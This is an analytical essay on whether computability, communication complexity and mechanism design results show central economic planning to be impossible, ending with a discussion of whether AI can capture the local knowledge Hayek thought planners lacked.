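In the 1930s logicians proved that some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, however long it runs. Some opponents of planning have since tried to show that central planning is one of these problems, so that no faster computer could make it possible. But a limit on all algorithms also applies to traders and their computers, unless people can work out things that no computer can. A proof that favours markets must therefore either show that planners face a difficulty that traders don't, or assume that people have this ability.

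### A price for everything that could exist

Murphy (2006), in *Cantor's Diagonal Argument*, took aim at Lange's planning board, which posts prices and corrects them by trial and error. His argument has four steps:

1. Markets keep introducing new goods, so a board that wants to match them needs prices for goods nobody makes yet.
2. The board must therefore list a price for every conceivable good.
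3. There are uncountably many conceivable goods.
4. Nobody can write out an uncountable list, even with endless paper and endless time.

On this view, a planning board in 1936 should already have listed laptops. Factories would have supplied none at any price, and the board would have raised the price until nobody asked for one.

A set is countable if its members can go in a list, perhaps an endless one, in which each member has a place. The even numbers are countable, because the list 2, 4, 6 and so on reaches all of them. The German mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the decimals between 0 and 1 are not. Suppose somebody claims to have a complete list, and it begins:

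- 0.792…
- 0.364…
- 0.943…

We can build a new number by taking the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, the third digit of the third and so on, and adding 1 to each. The new number begins 0.874. It differs from every number on the list in at least one digit, so the list was not complete. (A small extra rule deals with endless nines and zeros.) The same method works for any other list.

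Step 3 is false. Cottrell, Cockshott and Michaelson, in *Is Economic Planning Hypercomputational?*, point out that Murphy explains Cantor's argument but never applies it to goods. One of Murphy's examples is the set of all possible books, but a book is a finite string of characters, so we can list all the one-character books, then the two-character books, and so on. Jablecki and Machaj (2008), in their own *Cantor's Diagonal Argument*, made this point in the journal that had published Murphy, and extended it to goods in general. A bolt could in theory have any length, and lengths are uncountable, but nobody can order or measure a bolt whose length takes infinitely many digits to state.

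A later paper, *Computability and economic planning*, tries to repair the proof with another of Cantor's theorems, that every set has more subsets than members. For a countable list of components, this gives uncountably many combinations only if some combinations contain infinitely many components, but every real product has a finite number of parts.

Uncountability does less work in the argument than Murphy suggests. The board could never finish printing a countable but endless list either, or even the finite list of all books up to a million characters long. What matters is step 2, that the board needs every price in advance. Jablecki and Machaj reply that it could price a new good when somebody proposes one, starting from the cost of its inputs and correcting for shortages. Private firms don't publish catalogues of everything they might one day make. (Jablecki and Machaj still reject Lange's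 scheme, because they think a planner who calculates with his own prices is only consulting his own opinion.)

Murphy had anticipated this reply. He answered that producers, not consumers, think up many new goods, and that managers under socialism may be less inventive. He also argued that a board that used common sense to decide which goods to list would have given up Lange's automatic procedure. Cottrell and colleagues largely accept the argument about the board, but say that Lange never meant his procedure to handle innovation. They would give several agencies a budget for experiments. Murphy's argument about inventiveness is the claim about discovery that Hayek and Kirzner had already made, and supporting it requires evidence about inventors rather than set theory.

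### An economy that imitates a computer

Turing used a variation on Cantor's trick to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the result is yes, the contrary program runs for ever, and if the result is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, either result is wrong, so no such algorithm can exist.

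Komendarczyk and colleagues, who wrote out Mises's axioms in formal logic, say that planning has the same limit. Their problem, called CALC, is to decide whether any feasible allocation in a given economy reaches a given target. They say that once they add production to their system, it will contain an economy for every computer program and every input. Presumably each economy's target will be reachable exactly when the corresponding program stops on that input. An algorithm that solved CALC for every economy could then determine whether each program stops on each input, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. They leave the proof to later work, and their computer-checked file doesn't include it.

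The claim is plausible, because some simple systems can imitate any program. Programmers can rewrite any program so that it only adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or checks whether a counter is at zero. Warehouses could serve as the counters. One recipe would add a crate, another would remove one, and a third would be permitted only when a warehouse was empty. The third kind of recipe is essential. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that if recipes only turn fixed numbers of whole units into others, an algorithm can always decide whether a given combination of stocks is reachable, although it may take unimaginably long. So the result depends on what the new production axioms allow.

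Even a proof would cover only a class of economies, not any particular one. Many cases in an undecidable class may still be easy, and the hard ones need endless time. This axiom system assumes that time never ends, so an economy can simulate a program that runs forever.

Real planners have limited stocks and want to know whether they can reach a target by a certain date. Suppose a workshop has five machines and can assign each one to any of four jobs each week. Over four weeks there are about 1.1 trillion possible schedules, and a computer that checked a billion a second could check them all in eighteen minutes. Over a year there are more than 10¹⁵⁶ schedules, which no computer could check one by one. The question is still decidable, and the planners' difficulty is running time.

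Even in an economy without a deadline, planners who can check any proposed plan will eventually find one that reaches the target, if one exists, by trying longer and longer plans. If none exists, they may never find out.

The parity objection applies here too, because if trading always revealed whether a target was reachable, a program could answer CALC by imitating the traders. Komendarczyk and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say their result complements the arguments of Mises and Hayek but does not supersede them. The result concerns algorithms on physical machines, so it doesn't rule out an omniscient planner, nor does it assume that people can outdo computers.

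### Ann, Ben and one loaf

Komendarczyk and colleagues also announce, again without proof, a theorem about prices that they say recovers Mises's argument. The theorem relies on symmetry. Suppose there is one loaf, and Ann and Ben have the same options, can use the same things and rank their ends in the same way. If we swap their names throughout a description of this economy, the description remains true. So any formula that is true of giving the loaf to Ann is also true of giving it to Ben. Komendarczyk and colleagues conclude that no formula in their language can express which allocation is best for society, and that adding prices to the language makes such a formula possible.

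The symmetry means that no formula can favour Ann over Ben or Ben over Ann, but this isn't enough to prove the conclusion, because a formula could still count both allocations as best. One familiar standard counts an allocation as best if nobody can get something they rank higher without somebody else getting something they rank lower. This standard uses only rankings, and it allows giving the loaf to either person but not letting it rot.

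Prices don't distinguish Ann from Ben either. If the loaf costs 3 and each of them has 3 to spend, their situations are still symmetrical. Giving Ann more money would break the tie, but so would drawing lots or having planners give her wants more weight. The new symbol in the formal language could also stand for shadow prices or hours of labour just as well as for market prices. Mises's conclusion still requires showing that only exchange between owners can supply suitable numbers.

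### Can a mind explain itself?

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology, Hayek treated the nervous system as an apparatus for classifying the signals it receives. *The Incompleteness of Central Planning* (Nguyen, 2024) quotes Hayek's view that an explaining agent can deal only with things that have "a degree of complexity lower than its own". This implies that no mind can fully explain itself.

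Counting gives a rough idea of why. A panel of ten switches can be in 1,024 different states, so a second ten-switch panel needs all its switches to record the state of the first, leaving none for anything else. A panel that had to record its own state and also work out what to do next would need more switches than it has.

This limits complete explanation, but not every kind of self-knowledge. A program can be written to print its own full text, for example, but it is much harder for a system to foresee everything it will do. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, compares Hayek's limit to Turing's result that, in general, nobody can be certain without running a program that it will finish. Caton also shows that Hayek was describing the nervous system as a deterministic machine. Hayek's limit therefore applies to both minds and computers, and doesn't assume that minds can do more.

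Planners and their computers are part of the economy, so the economy is more complex than they are, and they cannot explain it in full detail. Moreno-Casas and colleagues argue that this self-reference makes complete control of an economy impossible. In *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, Megger (2025) explains that nobody inside such a system can predict it accurately, because their own actions change what happens.

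That goes too far, because a forecast can allow for its own effects. Suppose people buy 60 tonnes of sugar plus half of whatever amount the planners forecast. A forecast of 100 tonnes would be wrong, because people would then buy 110, but a forecast of 120 would be right. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that at least one forecast will come true as long as people's response has no sudden jumps and stays within fixed bounds. The planners would still have to know how people respond, which is Hayek's knowledge problem again.

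Shopkeepers and investors are part of the economy too, and none of them can explain it. A market works without anyone explaining the whole, as Hayek's followers would point out, but planners may not need a full explanation either. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a model of the air inside. An economy is far harder to manage than a room, but Hayek's limit doesn't establish how much of an economy planners would have to understand to manage it well.

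### Equilibrium prices that no algorithm can find

The economist Kumaraswamy Velupillai objected to equilibrium theory itself. According to Cottrell and colleagues, he found that Arrow and Debreu's proof that an equilibrium exists relies on non-constructive mathematics, in which one can prove that something exists without giving a way to find it.

A standard example of a non-constructive proof is the proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. This proof doesn't show which case holds, but another proof shows that √2 raised to the power √2 is irrational. A non-constructive proof that something exists therefore leaves open whether there is a method for finding it. In 1967 Scarf published an algorithm for finding approximate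 equilibrium prices.

Marcel Richter and Kam-Chau Wong proved a stronger result in 1999: some exchange economies have no computable equilibrium, even though a computer can calculate everybody's wants and possessions to any accuracy. No algorithm can produce the digits of a set of equilibrium prices in such an economy, however long it runs. Alain Lewis had found a related limit on individual choice among infinitely many options in 1985.

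These results concern exact equilibria. Suppose the steel market balances to within a gram at every price between 39 and 41, but balances exactly at only one of them. A computer may be unable to find that price, but it can easily find one that is good enough. More generally, if a computer can calculate how much people would buy and sell at any prices, it can try finer and finer grids of prices until every market balances to within a gram. This may take far too long, but it will eventually succeed. Nobody needs a more exact balance, since people pay in whole pence and weigh goods on imperfect scales.

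Cottrell and colleagues, who also make the parity objection, conclude that neither markets nor planning can reach exact equilibrium. That is a problem for Lange and Dickinson, who wanted planners to reach it, but it doesn't rule out planning with a more modest aim.

Nguyen uses Velupillai's work to argue that people's preferences are not computable. The result Nguyen quotes is that no procedure can decide, for every possible rule of choice, whether the rule produces a consistent ranking. A particular person's preferences can still be computable. If Ann ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, any computer can store her ranking as a list of three items.

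### Do people see truths that machines cannot?

Nguyen's main argument grants the planners all relevant information and a computer of any power. It goes roughly like this:

1. Gödel proved that no algorithm can settle every question of arithmetic.
2. The human mind can recognise truths that no algorithm can reach.
3. People use this ability in running an economy, for example when entrepreneurs make judgements about an uncertain future.
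4. So no central computer can replace them.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. Gödel concluded, in a passage Nguyen quotes, that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are questions of arithmetic that even the mind cannot settle. The British physicist Roger Penrose has defended the first possibility. He argues that for any consistent system of axioms, a mathematician can see that a certain statement is true although the system cannot prove it. But she can see this only if she knows that the system is consistent, and she might have no way of knowing that for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. A machine can also prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true.

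Nguyen also argues that new information gives an algorithm more work but helps a creative mind find a shorter way. The example is a curve through data points. A curve of degree nine can pass through any ten points, but an eleventh may require a completely different curve. This is a good reason not to use such curves. A program can instead fit a straight line and update it with a few sums when a new point arrives.

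Gödel's work does not support the third step, because seeing that an unusual statement of arithmetic is true is very different from judging whether a new kiln will be profitable. Even if people do have powers that computers lack, a planning office could use its staff's judgement as well as its computers, so the argument works only against planning by machine alone.

Nguyen does find a weak point in Cottrell and colleagues' argument that a computer can solve any problem people can solve by trading. The argument relies on a broad form of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can carry out any calculation that people can. Nobody has proved this broad form, so the claim that every limit on planners also binds markets isn't a theorem. But Nguyen gives no example of an economic task that people can do but no computer could.

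### Is the economic problem a computation at all?

Megger thinks the whole discussion of algorithms starts from the wrong problem. In his view, an economy's main task is to adapt to local events that nobody foresaw, not to divide known resources among known goals. He argues that no algorithm can do this, first because people cannot fully express what they value and know, so nobody can collect the data. His second reason is that social processes do not follow an algorithm, because human judgement may not follow one.

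The first reason is Hayek's knowledge argument in different words. A problem is non-computable if no algorithm can solve it even given the right inputs. Missing inputs are a serious difficulty for planners, but they don't make planning non-computable, just as missing test results don't make diagnosis non-computable.

For the second reason, Megger relies on Penrose and on the American philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for answering written questions in Chinese. People outside receive sensible answers and think he understands the language, but he is only matching symbols. Searle concluded that following rules isn't the same as understanding. He may be right, but the people outside still get good answers. If a computer could produce good plans by following rules, planners could use them whether or not it understood anything.

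Megger says that theories of complex systems could support the second reason instead. Many complex systems are hard to predict because small differences in their starting conditions grow quickly. But these systems can still follow exact rules at every step, so being hard to predict does not make them non-algorithmic.

Megger concedes more to the planners than most Austrians do. He calls Mises's emphasis on a common unit a mistake, because an algorithm can work out which goods a given stock of resources could produce without adding anything up in money or hours. He also follows the American economist James Buchanan, who wrote that a market "is not a means toward the accomplishment of anything". This makes it harder for Megger to defend his conclusion that markets adapt better than planners, because if an economy has no goal apart from the choices people make in it, he needs some other standard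 for comparing them. He could use wealth or the number of new products, but he would need evidence.

The Polish logician Witold Marciszewski, another critic of planning, took nearly the opposite view of computation. Marciszewski (2005), in *Wolny rynek jako system przetwarzania informacji* (The Free Market as a System of Information Processing), described the market as a computing system and argued that it computes more efficiently than a planning office. His example of an unmanageable problem is finding the shortest tour of 20 towns. A computer checking a million orders a second would need 77,000 years to check all 2.4 billion billion or so. He wrote that no other exact method had been found, but one published in 1962 needs only about 400 million steps, which the same computer could finish in about seven minutes at a million steps a second. That method would still take far too long for a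 few hundred towns.

Marciszewski would keep each problem small enough that local decision-makers can find exact solutions where a central office cannot. This works only if they can safely ignore most of what happens elsewhere, and Marciszewski relies on prices to convey what they can't ignore. Like Shalizi's processors linked by prices, this arrangement doesn't settle who should own the factories.

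Marciszewski adds that people calculate with quantities they cannot write down. His example is a manufacturer he had observed for years, who seemed to sense what people would buy. During the German occupation this man made flour mills and oil presses small enough for villagers to use secretly in their barns, and after the war he made car wheels. Marciszewski calls this analogue computing and admits that others have accused him of stretching the word "compute". His argument holds even if some possible computer could match the manufacturer, because the man knew from his village childhood what villagers would risk, and no official with a set of equations knew that.

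Like tacit knowledge, this supports local decisions more than it supports private ownership, as one of Marciszewski's own examples shows. On his account, the Soviet army made better local decisions than the German army in the Second World War, even though the Soviet Union had a planned economy. He writes that a Soviet front commander could use every kind of force under his command without asking anyone, while a German infantry commander who needed aircraft had to send a request to Berlin.

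## What can be proved about communicating dispersed knowledge?

People who make decisions locally still need some information from elsewhere, and Hayek thought that prices convey it very concisely. Economists later turned this claim into theorems by asking how much people must tell one another before they can be sure that resources are going to their best uses. Leonid Hurwicz began this work in 1960, and it grew into mechanism design, the study of which rules give the best results when people know things that others don't.

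### Hurwicz's message exchange

Hurwicz shared a Nobel prize for this work, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) explains his model. He treated any procedure for allocating goods as a game in which people send messages to one another or to a message centre, and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. Markets, auctions and planning offices all fit this description, so economists can compare them by how much communication they require.

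The comparison is easier if we ask only what it takes to confirm a good outcome and ignore how people find one. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) describes an all-knowing outsider who publicly announces a proposal. Each person accepts or rejects it, using only what they know about their own wants and resources. If everyone accepts, the outcome must be efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

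Suppose Ann has bread and Ben has oranges. The outsider proposes a price of two oranges a loaf, and a trade of three loaves for six oranges. Each accepts if there is no other amount they would rather trade at that price. If both accept, no other division can suit both better. Anything Ann preferred would have to be worth more at that price than what she is getting, because otherwise she would have chosen it. The same is true of Ben, but their shares cannot both rise in value because the total stock of bread and oranges is fixed.

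This announcement contains two separate numbers, the price and the amount traded. For a larger exchange economy, the count is the number of people times one less than the number of goods, so Pareto's economy of 100 people and 700 goods would need 69,900 numbers. That is his 70,699 unknowns minus 799 that follow from the others, because purchases must match supplies and everyone's budget must balance. A full description of even one person's wants could take infinitely many numbers, since it would have to rank every possible combination of goods.

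### The smallest possible message

In 1974 Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved that, under certain conditions, no procedure can confirm efficient outcomes with fewer numbers than the competitive price procedure uses. They imagined swapping people between economies. If the same announcement served two different economies, Ann from the first and Ben from the second would also accept it if they were in the same economy, because each responds only to their own circumstances. In a large family of cases the outcome would then be inefficient, so each of those economies needs its own announcement. Competitive prices provide just enough different announcements.

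James Jordan added in 1982 that the competitive mechanism is the only one of this minimum size that never leaves anyone worse off than if they had refused to trade. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the minimum-size result to economies with production.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The economy is convex, which excludes fixed costs and savings from large-scale production.
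- People respond honestly.
- The outcome has to be exactly efficient, not just good.
- A small error in a message cannot change its meaning drastically.
- Somebody has already found the right announcement, and people only have to confirm it.

The condition about errors rules out packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.27 and 0.85 become 0.2875. Without some restriction, a single number could carry everything. But 0.2999 unpacks into 0.29 and 0.99, while 0.3000 unpacks into 0.30 and 0.00, so a tiny error ruins the second number. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several definitions of informational efficiency and found that Mount and Reiter's theorem is true under some of them, including the one Walker considered best, and false under others.

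The theorem supports Hayek against a planner who wants to collect every formula for supply and demand, as Lange's computer of 1967 would have had to do. It does not count against Lange's earlier planning board, which also announced prices and observed quantities. *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation* (Chander, 1983) proves a similar result for a procedure based on the socialist planning ideas of Fred Taylor, one of the Americans Hayek had answered in 1935. It shows that no decentralised procedure with similar properties can use fewer numbers than this one.

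Cockshott and Cottrell have two objections to this approach. The first is that a real number can have endless digits and so carry infinite information. They think this can be fixed, and Nisan and Segal did so by showing that if people round their messages, the number of bits grows in proportion to how many numbers they send. The second is that the theory ignores the work of broadcasting messages, even though mailing everyone's message to everyone else would take a number of letters proportional to the square of the population. That is true, but people in a competitive market don't need all the messages. In Pareto's economy, each person has to check only 699 prices and their own purchases.

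The assumption of exact efficiency matters more. In 1977 Xavier Calsamiglia showed that with increasing returns there may be no finite list of numbers that is enough, even for dividing one good between two people. Nisan and Segal found that a modest number of bits is enough if the good comes in small units, a slightly imperfect division is acceptable, and people's values meet a mild condition. Tian (2004), in *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms in Economies with Increasing Returns*, combined income transfers with Lange's rule that prices equal marginal cost. The messages are then finite, and the possible results include every efficient outcome but may also include inefficient ones.

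A centre that accepts near-efficiency may not need prices. Groves and Hart, in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, studied an allocator who receives one request from each firm and fills the requests in full until the resource runs out. If the firms calculate their requests suitably, average output approaches the best achievable with full information, because variations in individual requests largely cancel out. Suppose 10,000 firms each ask for about 10 tonnes, typically give or take 5. Their total will usually be within about 500 tonnes of 100,000, so a supply of 100,000 will meet nearly all the requests. But the firms in this model are a team with a common aim, so none of them exaggerates its request.

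### Finding the best allocation means finding prices

The computer scientist Nisan and the economist Segal dropped the assumption of convexity and allowed indivisible goods, such as machines or radio licences. They looked for the allocation with the greatest total value, assuming that people can express their values in money.

Suppose an official wants to give a boat to whoever values it most. She asks Ann and Ben each whether the boat is worth at least 40 to them. Ann says yes and Ben says no. The official now knows that Ann should have the boat. She has also learned a price, because at 40 Ann would be willing to buy the boat and Ben would not. Nisan and Segal proved that whenever an exchange of messages establishes which allocation is best, the messages also imply supporting prices, at which each person is content with what they get.

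This partly vindicates Mises, since planners cannot identify the best allocation without learning numbers that work as prices. But the official learned hers by asking questions, without anyone selling anything, so the theorem does not support the claim that such numbers can come only from exchange between owners. It also assumes that people can value things in money, so it cannot show where a common unit must come from. Segal extends the result to many other standards for a good outcome. Under these standards, the way to confirm an outcome that reveals the least information is to give each person a set of options and check that they would not prefer any of them to the proposed outcome.

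The supporting prices may also be very unlike shop prices. They may differ from person to person, and a pair of items may have a price that isn't the sum of the two items' prices.

### Why the messages can become enormous

A van and a trailer are often worth more together than apart. Suppose Ann values the van at 3, the trailer at 2 and the pair at 10, while Ben values them at 8, 7 and 10. Every way of dividing the two items between them gives a total value of 10. Cora is like Ann except that she values the van at 4, and Dan is like Ben except that he values the trailer at 6. Every division between Cora and Dan also gives 10.

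If one announcement confirmed the same allocation for both couples, Cora and Ben would also accept it, and so would Ann and Dan. For Cora and Ben, the only best division is the van to her and the trailer to him, which gives 11. For Ann and Dan, the same division gives 9, the worst they can do. No division is best for both of these pairs, so each couple needs its own announcement.

The same reasoning applies to any other change in Ann's values, so the announcements must distinguish between all the sets of values she could have. This takes as much communication as describing her values completely. With *m* items, she may have a different value for each of 2ᵐ − 1 combinations, which is 1,048,575 numbers for 20 items.

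Settling for a rough answer doesn't necessarily help. Two people can always secure at least half of the maximum total value by giving everything to whoever values it more. To see what a better guarantee would take, suppose Ann and Ben are dividing twenty items. For each of them, fewer than ten items are worth 0, more than ten are worth 1, and exactly ten are worth either 0 or 1, depending on the person and the set. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten items from twenty. A total of 2 is possible only if Ann can use some ten items and Ben can use the other ten. If they miss such a split, they get at most 1, which is half the maximum. If no such split exists, the maximum is 1 and every worse division is worth 0. So a procedure that guarantees more than half has to find the best division every time.

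Ann's list of useful sets consists of 184,756 yes-or-no answers. By the swapping argument, any such procedure must sometimes exchange at least that many bits. The bound is close to exact here, because Ann can send her list and Ben can then work out the best division and announce it.

For 20 items this is no obstacle, since 184,756 bits is about 23 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. But the amount of data grows rapidly with the number of items. Nisan and Segal calculated that 40 items would take about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing. Sixty items would take about 15 million gigabytes.

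A problem's communication complexity is the number of bits that people with separate information must exchange to solve it. Unlike the results about PPAD, lower bounds on this number need no hardness assumption. They hold for each particular number of items, and would hold even if P equalled NP or everyone had a computer of unlimited speed. Nisan and Segal thought that communication was also a tighter limit than computation in practice. When they wrote, software could find the best allocation of hundreds of items if it had the bids, but no simulation had collected the necessary information for more than about a dozen.

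The bounds apply to markets as well, because the proof covers haggling, auctions and newspaper advertisements as well as planners' questionnaires. If traders exchange fewer bits than the bound, they cannot guarantee a better allocation than giving everything to one person. Anyone who uses the theorem against planners therefore has to explain why an imperfect allocation is acceptable from markets but not from planners.

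Much depends on how people value combinations. The table gives Nisan and Segal's results for two people and 20 items:

| How people value the items | Numbers needed for the best allocation | If less will do |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination may matter | At least 1,048,575 | More than half the maximum takes at least 184,756 bits |
| Each item adds less value the more a person already has | At least 184,755 | Half the maximum takes about 20 numbers from each person |
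| A rise in one item's price never reduces demand for another | 20 | The bits needed to get very close grow only polynomially |
| All items are identical | At least 20 | For any chosen accuracy, the bits grow with the logarithm of the number of items |

In the third case, an ordinary price for each item is enough. Nisan and Segal's method finds these prices with a central computer, which solves a linear program by announcing trial prices and asking each person whether they would prefer another set of items to the one they are due to get. This method approaches the answer faster than the auctions other researchers had proposed, in which prices rise step by step.

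Which row best describes capital goods is an empirical question. Machines are often useful only in combination, as a locomotive is with track, and the second and third rows exclude that. But the large figures are for the worst case. Nisan and Segal showed that the average case can be just as bad for some patterns of values, but they didn't claim that those patterns were realistic. They hoped auction designers would show which kinds of values their auctions handle well, and it seems fair to ask the same of people who design plans.

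### Cockshott and Cottrell's count

Cockshott and Cottrell claimed that a planned economy would need less communication than a market, and counted the bits to prove it. In their model there are *n* firms, each of which makes one product by one method and buys from *m* suppliers (so *m* no longer counts items). In each round of the market, each firm asks each of its suppliers for a price, receives a quote, sends an order and gets a dispatch note with the goods. Each of these four messages takes 2 bits to show which kind it is and *b* bits for its content, so a round takes 4*nm*(*b* + 2) bits.

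Under the plan, the planners send the orders and dispatch notes stay the same. Together these take 2*nm*(*b* + 2) bits. Nobody asks for prices. In the first round, firms send the planners their recipes, which takes about as many bits as the price messages would have. After that, firms report only their stocks, which takes so few bits that Cockshott and Cottrell ignore them.

With a million firms, 100 suppliers each and 32-bit numbers, there are 100 million firm-supplier pairs, and each message has 34 bits. The market needs 13.6 billion bits a round, and the plan needs 6.8 billion in each round after the first. Cockshott and Cottrell add that the market would need invoices and payments, and that planners would need fewer rounds because they could calculate where the economy should end up and move straight towards it.

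The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is uneven because firms in the plan report a recipe again only if it has changed, while firms in the market ask for every price again in every round. In the same paper, Cockshott and Cottrell calculate that if the price of a cup of coffee changes once a year, it conveys only about 0.004 of a bit on an ordinary day. If suppliers announced only price changes, most of the market's extra 6.8 billion bits would disappear whenever prices were steady.

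The saving also depends on "assuming no technical change", a condition Cockshott and Cottrell mention in passing. If every recipe changed in every round, firms would have to send the planners another 6.4 billion bits each time. The plan would then need 13.2 billion bits, almost as many as the market would. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change, so a model in which production methods are known and fixed leaves out the point in dispute.

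Even without technical change, a firm usually has a choice of methods. Suppose each firm could combine its inputs in any of ten ways. In a market, it can compare them at the prices its suppliers have quoted, without sending any more messages. Planners who wanted to choose for the firms would need descriptions of all ten methods from every firm, or about 64 billion bits. Mount and Reiter's theorem describes this reduction in communication, which is possible because prices let a firm use what it knows about its methods without telling anyone. Planners could achieve the same reduction by sending prices to firms, as Lange proposed.

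None of these totals is large. Sixty-four billion bits is 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so the number of bits doesn't rule out either system. The harder questions are whether a firm knows all ten methods, whether it can write them down when some of that knowledge may be tacit, and whether it would report them honestly.

Hayek neglected the fact that firms learn from the quantities people order as well as from prices, as Cockshott and Cottrell rightly point out in their later essay. A supermarket probably sends its warehouse far more orders in a day than it makes price changes. Cockshott and Cottrell leave open which channel matters more, and suggest studying real firms or simulating them to find out.

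### Will people tell the truth?

Everything so far assumes that people answer honestly. In 1972 Hurwicz introduced the term "incentive compatible" for a procedure in which everyone does best by reporting truthfully. He showed that in an ordinary exchange economy with a limited number of people, no procedure that they join voluntarily can be both incentive compatible and always efficient. This includes markets, because a large buyer can push a price down by pretending to want less.

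The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates the problem with a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Suppose each values it at somewhere between 0 and 1,000, with every figure equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. They each write down a price at the same time. If Peter's price is at least as high as Erika's, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

If both were honest, they would trade whenever Peter valued the piano more. But Erika gains by asking for more than her true value, since this usually raises the price and only occasionally loses the sale. Peter similarly gains by offering less than his. In the best outcome that self-interested bidding allows, Erika keeps a piano worth 300 to her and 540 to Peter, because she asks for 450 and he offers about 443. They trade only if Peter values the piano at least 250 more than she does. They miss about 44% of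 the worthwhile sales, but those are the ones with the smallest gains, so they still obtain about 84% of the total possible gain.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no other rule would do better on average for Erika and Peter. More generally, no procedure captures all the gains from trade if neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, people may refuse to take part, and nobody else puts in money. This applies both to private haggling and to a planning office that asks for reports. The loss becomes small for standard goods with many buyers and sellers, because nobody has much influence on the price. It matters more for a one-off deal, such as a machine that a single factory makes for a single customer.

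A centre with money can get round the theorem. It could charge Peter whatever value Erika reports and pay Erika whatever value Peter reports. Neither can change their own price by lying, so both may as well be honest. The piano changes hands whenever Peter values it more than Erika does. But Peter pays 300 and Erika receives 540, so the centre must provide the other 240, which is the whole gain from the trade. If the centre can compel people to take part, it can design payments that add up to zero and still make honesty the best policy on average, provided it knows how likely each value is. Unlike private traders, a state can tax and compel, but it can do so in a market economy too. The Academy says that markets are often ill suited to paying for public goods, and that taxing the people who use those goods may work better.

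Mechanism design also includes the revelation principle. Whatever people achieve under any set of rules, a centre could achieve by collecting everyone's private information and using it in a way that makes honesty the best policy. In principle, a planning office could therefore reproduce the results of any market, even if everyone were selfish. But the principle puts no limit on how much information people can report. Nisan and Segal note that with 30 items, a full report could contain more than a billion values. The centre must also stick to its announced rule after it has read the reports.

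Encouraging honesty can require more communication. In *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, Reiter and Reichelstein (1988) showed that messages generally have to contain more numbers than Mount and Reiter's theorem requires if each person's message must also be their best choice given what the others send.

Nisan and Segal describe how to extend the piano payments to a whole economy. After the allocation, everyone reports how much they gained, and the centre pays each person the total of everybody else's gains. Each person's own gain plus this payment equals the gain of the whole economy, so nobody profits from misleading the centre about which allocation is best. The centre can recover the money by charging each person a fee equal to what the others could have gained without them. Working out the fees may mean solving the problem again with each person left out, which for a million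 firms would mean a million extra plans, though shortcuts exist in some cases. The scheme also depends on people acting separately, because two managers who agreed to exaggerate their gains would increase each other's payments.

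## Can machine learning supply the knowledge that planners lack?

With machine learning, planners might not need to reward honest answers, because they could watch what people do instead of asking them questions. The software finds patterns in examples, so no programmer has to write out the rules. A program that has processed a million past loans, for instance, can estimate who will repay a new one, even if no banker can explain how to tell. Jack Ma, who founded the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, expects planning to grow because, with enough data, "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process*).

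If Ma is right, Hayek's premise that some important knowledge cannot reach a central planner is in trouble.

### Sensors, records and skills

Gmeiner and Harper argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* that planning by AI would fail, but they concede a lot to the planners. Many production lines already report their output in real time, phones record where their owners go and what they look up, and often only the law keeps such records from a government. Gmeiner and Harper conclude that AI "seriously undermines" the arguments of Mises and Hayek, but think a calculation problem remains.

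Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe three ways AI turns local knowledge into something a head office can store and copy. It makes written records searchable, including old paper ones. It extracts skills from recordings of people at work. For example, a model could learn to recognise the sound of a failing bearing from thousands of recordings, even if no mechanic could describe it. It also finds patterns that nobody knew, such as signs of fraud in card payments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's headquarters, with data from every till, may now know more than a local shopkeeper about surplus stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

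Hayek wrote that the knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work* concludes from this that not even an all-powerful language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text) could handle such knowledge. That doesn't follow, because such a model can learn from individual transcripts and receipts as well as from statistics.

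Part of Hayek's premise had weakened long before current machine learning models. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". But the company still relied on market prices for its flour and ovens.

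### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also built a mathematical model of a company with a headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Each manager can put effort into things that no contract can specify, like learning what the neighbourhood wants to eat. A manager who owns her café still benefits from that effort if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to make the effort. If nobody else can acquire her knowledge, moving ownership to headquarters weakens her incentive and doesn't strengthen anyone else's.

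AI changes this result if it can copy what she knows. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge, and gain by coordinating all the cafés. With *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of *K*, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

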